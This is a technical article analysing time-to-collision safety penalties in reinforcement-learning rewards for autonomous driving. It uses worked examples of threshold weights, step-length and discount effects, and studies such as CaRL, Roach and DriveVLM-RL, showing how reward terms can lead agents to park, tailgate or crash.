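The same papers add a log-normal bonus for time headway. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* fits the curve to 1,341 recorded car-following events (μ = 0.4226, σ = 0.4365). Before weighting, the bonus peaks at about 0.66 per step at a headway of 1.26 seconds and falls to about 0.38 at 2 seconds. *Vision-based DRL Autonomous Driving Agent with Sim2Real Transfer* (2023) reports the same peak. A car that holds the ideal headway for 100 steps ends in the state it started from but collects about 66, so this term is not potential-based either. In a task that ends, such a bonus can also make a longer drive more attractive, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* observes of repeated bonuses in general.

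A multiplicative factor amounts to a penalty proportional to progress, and it isn't potential-based either. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards the percentage of the route completed in each step, multiplied by penalty factors, and subtracts a penalty if the drive ends in a serious infraction. The route is worth only 100 points, so the agent can't collect more by lingering. That rules out one kind of reward loop, but it doesn't make the factors potential-based. Suppose that one factor is 0.5 at low TTC, and that two cars complete the same route in the same time and end in the same state. If one car covers 10% of the route at low TTC and the other covers none of it at low TTC, only the first loses reward, by 5 points. In *Beyond Policy Support*, which applies a TTC factor below 3 seconds, progress is never negative, so later steps can't restore the lost reward.

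### What each form charges for

The table compares four stretches of driving in which TTC stays at 2 seconds, with steps of 0.1 seconds and no discounting. The per-step penalty is 1. The factor of 0.5 multiplies a reward of 1 per metre. The potential is TTC divided by 4 seconds, capped at 1. TTC starts above 4 seconds and returns there in every row except the last.

| Time and speed at low TTC | Distance | Per-step penalty | Factor on progress | Potential difference |
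|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s at 15 m/s | 30 m | −20 | −15 | 0 |
| 4 s at 7.5 m/s | 30 m | −40 | −15 | 0 |
| 4 s at 15 m/s | 60 m | −40 | −30 | 0 |
| 2 s at 15 m/s, TTC still low at the end | 30 m | −20 | −15 | −0.5 |

A per-step penalty grows with the time spent at risk, so a car travelling at half the speed of another accumulates twice the penalty over the same 30 metres. A factor on progress reduces the reward according to the distance covered at risk, so both cars lose the same amount. A potential difference depends only on the change in potential between the start and the end.

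The total from a per-step penalty also depends on the simulator's step length. If the designer halves the step length without halving the penalty, the car spends twice as many steps at low TTC and its total penalty doubles. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the rewards for lane alignment and forward speed are proportional to the step length, but the TTC penalty is not, so shorter steps would increase the penalty's weight relative to those rewards. Multiplying the progress reward by a factor avoids this problem, because the car makes half as much progress in a step half as long.

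*Beyond Policy Support* penalizes both distance and time, since a car with a TTC below 0.95 seconds also receives a separate penalty at each step, even if it is hardly moving.

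## When does a safety penalty change the best policy?

A TTC penalty may leave the best policy unchanged even though it is not potential-based. Whether it does depends on how much true return the agent must give up to reduce the penalty, and on how much that reduces it.

Let J(π) be the expected true return of a policy π, and let C(π) be its expected exposure (its total penalty before weighting). If the penalty has weight w, the agent maximizes

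J(π) − w·C(π).

If later rewards are discounted, J and C are both discounted totals.

### The threshold weight

Let π* be the best policy without the penalty. Another policy π overtakes it when

w·(C(π*) − C(π)) > J(π*) − J(π).

The right-hand side is never negative, because π* has the highest true return. A policy with as much exposure as π*, or more, can therefore never overtake it. For a policy with less exposure, dividing gives

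w > (J(π*) − J(π)) / (C(π*) − C(π)).

Each alternative policy that reduces exposure loses some true return per unit of exposure avoided. The smallest of these ratios is the threshold penalty weight. π* remains optimal below this weight, and some other policy is better above it.

In an invented example, a car has to join a busy road. The reward is −1 for each second of the drive and −1,000 for a crash. If the car merges now, the drive takes 60 seconds, the probability of a crash is 0.001, and time-to-collision (TTC) is below the penalty's threshold for 3 seconds. The true return, which excludes the TTC penalty, is −60 − 1 = −61. If the car waits for a larger opening, the drive takes 70 seconds, the probability of a crash is 0.0005, and TTC stays above the threshold, so the true return is −70.5. Merging now is better by 9.5, but the penalty makes waiting the better policy if its weight is more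 than 9.5/3, or about 3.17 per second of low TTC.

Above that weight, the agent takes ten more seconds to reduce the probability of a crash by 0.0005, which is worth only 0.5 under the true reward. Without the TTC penalty, the true reward would have to deduct 20,000 for a crash before waiting became the better choice. In this decision, a TTC penalty of 3.17 per second has the same effect as multiplying the crash deduction by twenty.

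A third option changes the threshold. Suppose the car can also merge more gently, and that this takes 63 seconds, with a crash probability of 0.0008 and 1 second of low TTC. The true return of this gentler merge is −63.8. The table shows each policy's return, including the penalty, at five weights.

| Policy | Low TTC | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 3 s | **−61** | **−64** | −67 | −73 | −85 |
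| Merge gently | 1 s | −63.8 | −64.8 | **−65.8** | **−67.8** | −71.8 |
| Wait | 0 s | −70.5 | −70.5 | −70.5 | −70.5 | **−70.5** |

The gentle merge lowers true return by 2.8 but avoids 2 seconds of low TTC, so the threshold weight falls to 2.8 / 2 = 1.4. The agent now waits only at weights above 6.7.

As w grows in the table, the exposure of the best policy goes from 3 seconds to 1 and then to 0. Exposure can never rise with the weight. To see why, let π₁ be optimal at weight w₁ and π₂ at a larger weight w₂. Then

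J(π₁) − w₁C(π₁) ≥ J(π₂) − w₁C(π₂)

J(π₂) − w₂C(π₂) ≥ J(π₁) − w₂C(π₁).

Adding the two lines cancels the returns and leaves (w₂ − w₁)(C(π₁) − C(π₂)) ≥ 0, so π₂ has no more exposure than π₁. By the first line, π₂ also has no more true return than π₁.

Some methods rely on a penalty to change the best policy. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) sets a limit on a cost such as exposure, then slowly raises the penalty weight as the agent learns, until the agent meets the limit. A lemma in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) bounds the weight needed to enforce such a limit. The bound is the same kind of ratio as the threshold weight. It takes a policy whose cost is below the limit, and divides the return lost by switching to that policy by the gap between its cost and the limit.

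However, raising the weight can skip a sensible compromise. If the gentle merge took 68 seconds, its true return would be −68.8. It would beat merging now only at weights above 3.9 and waiting only at weights below 1.7, so no weight would make it the best policy. As the weight increased, the agent would switch directly from merging now to waiting.

### When any weight at all is enough

The car in the example has two or three separate options, but acceleration is continuous, which often makes the threshold weight zero. Suppose the driver can spend x fewer seconds at low TTC by lowering true return by x². This shape is typical because small departures from an optimum usually reduce return very little. The return lost per second is x²/x = x, which approaches zero as x shrinks. Any positive weight therefore changes the best policy.

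A safety penalty may change the best policy too little to matter. Suppose that avoiding x seconds of low time-to-collision (TTC) reduces the true return by x², and that the penalty has weight w per second. The agent then maximizes w·x − x², so it chooses x = w/2 and loses w²/4 of true return. At a weight of 0.1, it avoids 0.05 seconds of low TTC and loses 0.0025. The optimal policy is not strictly preserved, but a passenger would not notice the difference. In a choice between merging and waiting, the penalty has no effect until its weight passes a threshold, at which point the agent switches to waiting and the drive becomes ten seconds longer.

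The threshold is also zero when two policies tie for the highest true return but have different exposure. Any positive weight then makes the policy with more exposure suboptimal, but the designer loses no true return because the other policy's is the same.

### The same penalty at a different simulation rate

The threshold of 3.17 in the original merging example is per second, but most simulators apply a penalty at each step. The threshold is 0.317 per step at 10 steps per second and 0.158 at 20. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, merging immediately at 10 steps per second incurs 30 penalties and has a return of −67, which is better than waiting. At 20 steps per second, it incurs 60 penalties and has a return of −73, which is worse than waiting. Changing only the step rate therefore changes the best policy from merging immediately to waiting.

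The best policy flips because the designer fixed the time penalty per second but the low-TTC penalty per step. If the time penalty were also fixed per step, at 0.1, doubling the step rate would double both penalties per second. The threshold would then hardly move, from 0.317 to 0.325 per step. But the crash penalty applies only once, so a crash would count half as much as before relative to time and low TTC.

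Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) give the standard correction in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*. The designer states each continuing reward as a rate per second and multiplies it by the step length. Exposure is then measured in seconds, as in Criticality Metrics' *Time Exposed TTC (TET)*, which extends a measure originally defined for discrete steps to continuous time. A one-off crash penalty does not need this scaling.

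The discount factor needs a correction too, because the same γ per step means a shorter horizon in seconds when the steps are shorter. Tallec and colleagues raise a per-second discount factor to the power of the step length in seconds. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, uses 0.25 per second, or about 0.95 per 40-millisecond step.

Discounting can matter more than the penalty. With γ = 0.99 and 10 steps per second, the ten extra seconds at the end of the longer drive lower the return by 0.015, compared with 10 without discounting. If the merge comes in the first few seconds, its extra crash risk is discounted far less and lowers the expected return by at least 0.24. Waiting is then the best policy even without a safety penalty.

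*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten papers on driving in detail and found step lengths from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds. One paper calculates its reward every 100 milliseconds and gives the agent the sum of four rewards at each decision, so the total reward for a second of driving doesn't depend on how often the agent decides. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers. A reader who copies a penalty of 0.1 per step without knowing the step length may end up with a much larger or smaller penalty per second than the original.

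### A penalty that the best policy never incurs

Suppose the original best policy π* has no exposure at all. For any other policy π and any weight,

J(π*) − w·C(π*) = J(π*) ≥ J(π) ≥ J(π) − w·C(π).

The first step holds because C(π*) is zero, the second because π* is optimal without the penalty, and the third because a penalty cannot raise a return. So π* remains optimal however large the weight is. Any policy that was worse than π* stays worse, so the optimal policies with the penalty are exactly the originally optimal ones with no exposure.

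In the merging example, suppose a crash has a reward of −30,000. Merging now then has a true return of −90 and waiting has −85, so waiting is best, and adding a TTC penalty of any weight doesn't change that. This holds when the best policy under the true reward already avoids low TTC. The penalty can still help the agent find that policy sooner.

Zero exposure is a strict condition in traffic because other drivers cut in and brake, so almost every policy has some low TTC. But π* stays optimal as long as no policy has less exposure, because exposure that every policy shares cancels in the ratio. The TTC threshold also matters. Laughter takes critical values from earlier research that range from 1.25 seconds, for stretches of road where traffic streams cross, to 4 seconds, for measuring severity over time. If TTC in the example stays between 2 and 4 seconds during the merge, a penalty with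 a 1.25-second threshold never applies, so merging now is still best at any weight.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for a single known environment with discounting. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

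expected value of [R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the originally optimal actions and for no others. Ψ then gives the best expected return from each state under the new reward. Every potential-based term meets this condition, and so do many other terms that would fail on a different road or with a different true reward.

A harmless penalty meets the condition if the optimal actions avoid the penalty in every state. The old optimal returns can then serve as Ψ, because the penalty doesn't change them and can only lower the returns of other actions. A TTC penalty can't be avoided in every state. A car that is already 5 metres from its leader and closing fast will incur the penalty whatever it does, and the penalty may change how hard it should brake. The proof above covers only drives that start where the drives in C(π*) start. If a designer trains the car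 from ordinary starting positions and then tests it from near-crashes, the penalty may be harmless in training and still affect the test.

Unlike a potential-based term, a penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged can still change how the other policies rank. It lowers the return of every policy that incurs it, so an agent that learns only the second-best policy may learn a different one than it would have without the penalty.

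### Larger gaps, refused merges and parked cars

When the penalty weight passes the threshold, the agent adopts whatever behavior reduces exposure with the smallest loss of true return, which may not be the behavior the designer intended.

The mildest response to a safety penalty is to leave a larger gap. At a given closing speed, doubling the gap doubles TTC. A larger gap reduces a distance penalty for the whole drive, so the threshold weight depends on how long the drive lasts. Suppose a follower at 15 m/s incurs a penalty of 1 divided by the gap in metres for each second of driving. Falling back from 20 metres to 30 delays its arrival once, by 0.67 seconds, and reduces the penalty, before weighting, by 0.0167 every second afterwards. With a time penalty of 1 per second, no discounting and no crash risk, the threshold weight is about 0.67 for a one-minute drive and 0.067 for a ten-minute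 drive. The same distance penalty could therefore be harmless in short training drives and change the best policy in longer ones. A TTC penalty has no such effect on a steady follower, because it is zero at either distance.

Refusing a merge delays the agent more, and the agent will accept a longer wait as the weight increases. At a weight of 10 per second, the 3 seconds of low TTC in the example incur a penalty of 30, so the agent would wait up to about half a minute for an opening that avoids it, though in dense traffic such an opening may never come.

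If a safety penalty has a large enough weight, the best policy is not to drive. In an invented example, Knox and colleagues assign a return of 10 to a successful drive, −10 to a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and −5 to a car that never leaves its parking space. With these returns, parking and driving are equally good for an agent that succeeds once for every three crashes. If a safety penalty subtracts more than 15 from the return of a successful drive, parking is better than even a drive that is certain to succeed.

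Actual driving rewards often err in the other direction. Knox and colleagues estimated that seven of nine published reward functions give a higher return for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. Adding a moderate safety penalty to those seven is unlikely to keep the car parked. An agent with a large crash penalty may also stay parked because it correctly learns that it does not yet drive well enough to set off. Knox and colleagues call this a "conservative local optimum of not moving". It is a failure of learning, since there is a better policy that the agent hasn't found.

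*Beyond Policy Support* multiplies the progress reward by six safety factors. This removes the incentive to park, because the agent earns a little for moving forward even when all six are at their minimum. The paper also subtracts separate penalties, and these can still create an incentive to park.

### Tailgating at matched speed

A follower can also reduce its penalty by matching the leader's speed. TTC is then undefined and the penalty is zero, however small the gap. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) lists this among the main shortcomings of TTC.

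The car can also reach that position without incurring a penalty for TTC below 4 seconds. If its closing speed in metres per second is always a quarter of the gap in metres, TTC stays at 4 seconds. Closing from 20 metres to 5 this way takes about 5.5 seconds.

Following closely at the leader's speed is dangerous even though it incurs no TTC penalty. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, 5 metres apart. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, they collide 1.3 seconds after the leader starts braking, at a relative speed of 6 m/s. The TTC penalty applies only once the leader brakes, about a second before the crash. Laughter applied the same assumed braking to recorded traffic and found that 7.6% of the frames in which the follower was no faster than the leader would have ended in a collision.

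A penalty can therefore reduce exposure to low TTC and still increase crashes. Suppose the car in the merging example can also slip in just behind another vehicle at the same speed. The drive then takes 62 seconds and the probability of a crash is 0.003, for a true return of −65. There is no low TTC if we ignore the rare occasions when the vehicle ahead brakes. Compared with merging now, tailgating gives up 4 of true return to avoid 3 seconds of low TTC, so the agent tailgates at any penalty weight above 1.33 and is three times as likely to crash as if it merged now. It never waits, because waiting has the same exposure as tailgating and a lower true return.

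A small gap is attractive only if something in the reward other than the penalty favours it, such as the time saved here. A distance or headway term can then restore a penalty for being close. Delavari and colleagues note that, in the rewards they reviewed, headway terms discourage tailgating and TTC terms discourage states in which a collision is imminent. *How to Brake?* (2025), which trains an agent for emergency braking, uses both a TTC penalty and a distance term.

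### When crashing ends the penalties

A crash usually ends a simulated drive, and the penalties stop with it. Crashing is therefore the best policy if it gives a higher total reward than the best way of driving on. Abouelazm and colleagues penalize their car for every moment it waits behind an obstacle, so crashing becomes the best policy if the wait is long enough.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows how the size of a safety penalty can change the best policy in a task with four states. The agent can reach a goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one, and each step normally carries a penalty of 1. If entering the unsafe state also carries a penalty of 1, the best policy is to enter it. Raising that penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice. If the step to the goal sometimes fails, the agent is penalized for each attempt, so the penalty for entering the unsafe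 state must be higher. For the general case, the paper derives a sufficient penalty from three quantities: the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a step, the longest expected time to finish, and a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely.

A running safety penalty lowers the lowest reward, so it raises the crash penalty that this kind of guarantee requires. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula that shows by how much. They consider tasks without randomness in which a crash becomes unavoidable at most H steps before it happens, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. In their set-up, the agent pays an amount K at every step after a crash, forever. The agent always prefers safe actions if

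K > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. Paying K forever is equivalent to a single payment of K/(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 20, a single crash penalty of about 22 is enough for the guarantee to hold. Adding a safety penalty of up to 1 per step lowers r_min to −1 and raises the required crash penalty to about 145, so a crash penalty of 50 would no longer be enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) likewise finds that a sufficient failure penalty depends on the discounting, the dynamics and the reward shaping. It suggests choosing the smallest sufficient penalty, because an arbitrarily large one can impair exploration.

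The figure of 145 is a worst case, in which a car that drives safely receives the full penalty at every step forever. A distance penalty can come close to that. If the penalty is 1 divided by the gap in metres, a car stopped 2 metres behind another at a red light receives a penalty of 0.5 per step. At 10 steps per second, this adds up to 300 in a minute without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the total stays below 50 however long the light stays red. Three of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues describe subtract 10 for a crash. If a designer added this distance penalty to one of them, about two seconds in a queue would lower the return as much as a crash. Stopping farther back would reduce the penalty but not eliminate it.

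A very low TTC cannot last that long. If the follower keeps its speed, the cars collide when the TTC runs out. To hold TTC constant at T seconds, the follower must brake so that the gap shrinks by 63% every T seconds. From a gap of 1 metre and a TTC of 0.5 seconds, less than 2 centimetres would remain after two seconds. A car that stops behind its leader has no closing speed, so it receives no further penalty.

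Even a few seconds can add up, though. In Kumar and colleagues' reward, a crash costs 50 and ends the drive, while the TTC penalty reaches 1 per step before weighting. Fifty steps at the maximum would equal a crash, and fifty of their steps last two seconds. Imagine a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s and starts braking at 4 m/s² at the last possible moment, 28 metres away:

- If it brakes, it stops after 3.75 seconds and collects about 87 in TTC penalties.
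- If it doesn't brake, it crashes after 1.9 seconds and collects about 43 in TTC penalties plus 50 for the crash, or 93 in total.

Stopping scores only about 6 better than crashing, whereas the crash penalty alone would make the difference 50. If the designer multiplied the TTC penalty by 1.5 and left the crash penalty unchanged, crashing would score better, at −115 against −130 for stopping. This comparison leaves out discounting and the other terms in Kumar and colleagues' reward, including whatever the car would receive after stopping. A good policy would also rarely get into this position. If the car brakes equally hard from 60 metres away, TTC never falls below 4 seconds and the car incurs no TTC penalty, although it stops 32 metres short of the stationary vehicle.

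Penalties for how a drive ends can make crashing preferable to waiting, even without a safety term. In *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), the penalty for a collision is 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second, and the penalty for running out of time is 10. A crash at any speed below 9 m/s therefore carries a smaller penalty than a timeout. A car stuck behind an obstacle would receive a penalty of only 3 for hitting it at 2 m/s. Adding a distance penalty would make waiting even worse.

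*How to Brake?* gives the agent a constant reward if the episode ends without a collision. Crashing forfeits this reward, which increases the effective penalty for a crash. The reward helps most when the episode will end soon, as in emergency braking. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a reward 30 seconds away is discounted to 5% of its value.

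## What have trained driving agents done under these terms?

A trained agent does not always find the best policy for its reward. If a car learns to stand still, that may be the best policy under its reward, or training may have stopped short of a better one. Comparing the return from standing still with the returns from other achievable ways of driving under the same reward can show which happened. If any of those returns is higher, training failed; otherwise, the reward is at fault. Published studies seldom give enough detail for an exact comparison, but a rough one is often possible.

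### Three recent rewards that use TTC

| Reward | TTC term | Crash | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Subtracts up to 1.5 per step below 4 s | −50, ends the drive | 0.99 per 0.04 s |
| *Beyond Policy Support* | Reduces the progress reward below 3 s and subtracts a penalty below 0.95 s | −5 in place of 3.2 s of reward | 0.99 per 0.1 s |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Halves the progress reward for 500 steps after predicting a collision within 1 s | −1, ends the drive | 0.99 per 0.1 s |

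Kumar and colleagues cite *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control*, a 2020 car-following paper by Zhu and colleagues, as a precedent for both their TTC penalty and their log-normal gap bonus. The 2020 paper used the logarithm of TTC, which has no lower limit as TTC approaches zero. Kumar and colleagues' 2025 penalty uses a squared ratio that goes no lower than −1 before weighting.

The size of the 2025 paper's crash penalty is uncertain. The text sets it at −50, because every other term lies between −1 and 1. But the list of weights also gives crashes a weight of 50, and the reward formula multiplies the two, so read literally, the penalty is 2,500. With the paper's TTC weight of 1.5 and a crash penalty of 50, we get the case from the previous section, where crashing scored −115 and braking at the last moment scored −130. With a penalty of 2,500, braking scores far better than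 crashing.

The car should never get into that position anyway, because a separate rule overrides the agent and brakes fully whenever the gap is smaller than a safe distance. That distance allows for 1.5 seconds of reaction time and the difference between the two cars' braking distances. If the car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s, the rule starts braking about 51 metres away. It keeps TTC to a stationary vehicle above about 1.5 seconds whatever the agent has learned.

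Kumar and colleagues report that their trained controllers followed the vehicle ahead more closely and more smoothly than the human drivers in recordings from Athens, without compromising safety. They had argued that a TTC penalty alone could lead to very large gaps. The result doesn't test that argument, because their reward also gives up to 1.5 per step for keeping the desired gap. It also doesn't show that the TTC penalty kept the cars safe, since the braking rule would have prevented many collisions without it.

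*Beyond Policy Support* trains its agent offline, using only recorded drives, and evaluates driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the reward for the whole stretch is replaced with −5 and the agent gets no reward for anything later. Parking earns 0, which is better than crashing, and driving earns more than parking unless the penalties outweigh the reward for progress. The paper doesn't give the size of the time-to-collision penalty, so readers can't work out when parking would earn more than driving.

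The training objective also leaves the agent little room to learn to park. Besides the reward, it includes penalties for trajectories that are unusual in the data and a term for imitating the recorded drivers. The resulting policy is a compromise between the best policy for the reward and ordinary human driving.

### How strong is a factor of one half?

Jaeger and colleagues' agent, CaRL, receives up to 100 points for progress along the route. The episode ends if it crashes, runs a red light, leaves the road, takes a wrong turn or stands still for 90 seconds. It also loses one point for a crash or a red-light violation, but the main loss is the reward for the rest of the route. They kept this penalty small so that it wouldn't discourage an unskilled agent from setting off.

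The simulator predicts where all road users will be over the next second if they keep their speed. If the car would overlap with another road user, it receives half the usual progress reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 50 seconds away are discounted to less than 1% of their value, so one violation halves nearly all of the agent's discounted future reward. On a 1 km training route at CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, the discounted future reward without a violation is about 4.6 points. A violation lowers it by about 2.3 points, and a crash lowers it by 5.6.

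Jaeger and colleagues reason that a car earns the full reward by completing the route without any infraction, so the best policy for the reward is also best for the benchmark's score. Without discounting, the best policy can then always avoid the TTC penalty. But discounting also penalizes delay. At γ = 0.99 per step, a wait of about 7 seconds halves the value of everything that follows, which is as bad as a TTC violation. If waiting does not change the risk of a crash, the best policy without the TTC factor would not wait. With the factor, it waits up to about 7 seconds to avoid a violation and accepts the violation if the wait would be longer.

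A violation soon after another one carries a much smaller penalty. If the new violation restarts the 500 steps, one that comes 10 seconds after the previous violation only adds time at the end of the halving period, which loses about 0.03 points. So for a while the car has almost no incentive to avoid low TTC except the crash that might follow. The part of the network that estimates future reward receives the time left on the penalty, but the part that chooses actions doesn't.

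### The same reward with a different batch size

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with the one used to train Roach, a driving agent from 2021. Roach's reward adds up terms for how closely the car's speed, position and heading match values that hand-written rules calculate at each moment. With both rewards, the agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

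The benchmark has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km in CARLA, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five training runs. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded steps that PPO uses for each update.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
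|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The mini-batch size is not part of the reward and can't change which policy is best, so the fall from 34 to 2 is a failure of training. On many routes the Roach agent had settled into not driving, which earned good rewards for position and heading but a poor one for speed. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches reduce the random variation that might otherwise push an agent out of this behavior.

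CaRL gives a stationary car no reward for its position or heading. Its score rose from 31 to 64 with some changes to the agent, a mini-batch of 16,384, and 300 million training steps instead of 10 million. Comparing the two rewards reveals little about TTC, though, because they differ in almost every term.

### Waiting at green lights

Some Roach agents learned to wait at green lights. A car receives reward for standing still at a red light because the right speed there is zero. Lights in CARLA stay red much longer than they stay green, so an agent that remains stopped through a green light soon starts receiving reward again.

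An invented example shows that waiting at a green light need not be the best policy. Suppose a car earns 1 per step for having the right speed, which includes being stopped at a red light, and nothing while it waits at a green one. If the light is green for 10 seconds in every minute, a car that never leaves collects about 83% of the maximum, while a perfect driver collects all of it. But with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, driving is better only for an agent that crashes less than about once every 50 seconds. An agent early in training may crash more often than that. Jaeger and colleagues observed agents waiting at green lights after about 2 million steps, and many later stopped.

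Even then, the final agents tended to slow down before green lights. One slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s on the approach, and after passing the light it was moving at 5 m/s and still accelerating. Jaeger and colleagues presume that the agent was trying to catch the next red light. This behavior is harder to classify because stopping at a red light earns as much speed reward as driving does, and it postpones the risk of crossing the junction. For an agent that still crashes occasionally, slowing down could be its best policy.

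This kind of reward can take account of distance to other vehicles through the target speed, as in Jaeger and colleagues' reconstruction of the reward for Think2Drive, an agent from 2024. The target is 80% of the speed limit when the vehicle ahead is at least 20.5 metres away, and it falls steadily to zero at 8 metres. With a limit of 50 km/h, the target at 14 metres is about 5.3 m/s. The speed reward, which has a weight of 1, is 1 at the target speed and falls by 1 for every 7.5 m/s of deviation. The penalty for a crash is 1 plus the car's speed in m/s.

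A car standing 5 metres behind another receives the full speed reward at every step. A car also receives a reward of 1 for each metre it travels, so driving at the target speed yields more reward than standing still. The reconstructed agent scored only 7 on the benchmark, but it used a different learning method from Roach and CaRL, so the low score can't be attributed to the distance term.

### Adding safety terms instead of multiplying

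Jaeger and colleagues also trained agents in nuPlan, a simulator that runs 15-second scenes from recorded traffic. Its score combines progress, TTC, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. In one version of CaRL, they added the last three terms to progress in the same ratio instead of multiplying progress by them. If all four terms have the same scale, a parked car can collect 11/16 (69%) of the available reward until another vehicle hits it.

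In a scene of fixed length, parking is not the best policy, because a car that drives safely can collect the full reward. An agent can still get stuck parking, because its first attempts at driving risk the 69% it gets by staying parked. This was not much of a problem in nuPlan, where cars start at the recorded human driver's speed and some of the replayed traffic will hit a car that stops.

In CARLA, preliminary experiments with the same reward gave worse driving, which Jaeger and colleagues attribute to agents getting stuck in a policy of not driving. The reward itself might also be at fault. An episode ends when the car arrives, so if the safety terms add reward at every step, a slow drive accumulates more reward than a fast one.

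In nuPlan, the version that added the terms scored 93.9 overall and the version that multiplied them scored 91.3 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. When those vehicles reacted to the car, the scores were 93.1 and 90.6. The TTC part of the score was about 1 to 1.5 points higher with added terms. But that version also trained on twice as many steps, and its comfort and speed terms changed along with TTC.

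The multiplied version had needed the opposite correction. Agents drove aggressively because a car that finished its route before the 15 seconds were up had no more progress to earn and little reason to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues moved 60 of the 100 points to a bonus for each step without a crash. In nuPlan, a TTC violation halves the progress reward until the end of the scene, so after this change a violation can remove at most 20 points.

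### A penalty 200 times larger

In an older experiment, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, raised the penalty for risky driving near the edge of a track from 1 to 200 per step, while keeping the penalty for hitting an obstacle at 600. They used CarRacing, a simulator that shows a car from above on a track with obstacles. The edge penalty concerns distance to the edge of the track, not to other vehicles, and despite the paper's title it is not potential-based.

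The table shows the counts from 1,000 test episodes with each reward. DQN and DDPG are two other standard algorithms. DQN learns Q-values with a neural network, and DDPG also trains a separate network to choose actions.

| Algorithm | Times off the track | Times near the edge | Total survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 721 → 5 | 5,323 → 3,177 | 1,654 → 3,706 s |
| DDPG | 771 → 769 | 3,172 → 3,156 | 1,278 → 1,328 s |
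| DQN | 0 → 0 | 47 → 42 | 1,628 → 1,693 s |

The PPO agent went off the track far less often, even though it survived more than twice as long. Still, it survived an average of only 3.7 seconds per episode.

At the same time, Wu and colleagues lengthened training episodes from 700 steps to 1,200 and raised the bonus for reaching a new part of the track from 1 to 1.4. Since every step also carries a penalty of 1, the larger bonus raised a perfect driver's maximum net reward from 0 to 0.4 per step.

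The larger penalty also changed when training episodes ended, because an episode stops when its total reward reaches −400. Under the old reward, a car at the edge that earned no bonus lost 2 per step and could stay there for 4 seconds. Under the new reward, it reached the limit in two steps, or 0.04 seconds. The PPO result could come from any of these changes or a combination of them.

After the change, the DQN agent took no action in any test step, so it never left the track. Standing still earns a reward of −1 per step, and a competent driver can earn 0.4, so this was a failure of training. Wu and colleagues also blame the algorithm, which they consider too short-sighted for rewards of this kind. The DQN agent had also stayed on the track under the old reward, so the larger penalty may not have caused its inaction. The PPO agent drove, but it interrupted its forward movement so often that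 it was slower than the DDPG agent.

### Cars that hardly move

If the only reward term is a penalty for crashing, standing still can be optimal. Suppose a crash scores -1 and everything else scores 0. No policy can score above 0, and a parked car that nobody hits scores 0. Better training can't solve this, because driving safely scores no higher than staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues make the same point about an earlier system that had penalties only for collisions and for leaving the road. They explain that it learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers and because replayed traffic ran into stationary cars.

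In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained agents with eleven existing reward designs in one CARLA town and compared them with agents trained on their own design. The table shows results for five of the twelve designs at the end of training. The last column is the average distance divided by the average speed, a rough estimate of how long an episode lasted.

| Agent | Reward | Speed | Distance | Collision rate | Implied time |
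|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | −1 for a crash, otherwise 0 | 15.2 km/h | 14 m | 0.083 | 3 s |
| VLM-SR | Pays if the image matches a described goal | 1.5 km/h | 53 m | 0.024 | 129 s |
| LORD | Penalizes resemblance to a described danger | 15.8 km/h | 111 m | 0.063 | 25 s |
| ASAP-PPO | Progress, arrival and overtaking, minus penalties | 18.7 km/h | 67 m | 0.403 | 13 s |
| DriveVLM-RL | Target speed depends on apparent safety | 23.1 km/h | 1,347 m | 0.190 | 210 s |

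Huang and colleagues conclude that TIRL-SAC, the agent with the crash-only reward, barely moved. But a car that averages 15 km/h covers 14 metres in about 3 seconds, so the episodes were probably short. An episode also ends when the car strays more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane, and this reward doesn't penalize that. Swerving out of the lane at once scores 0, the same as parking or driving perfectly, so the agent had no incentive to learn to drive. It didn't learn to drive under either explanation.

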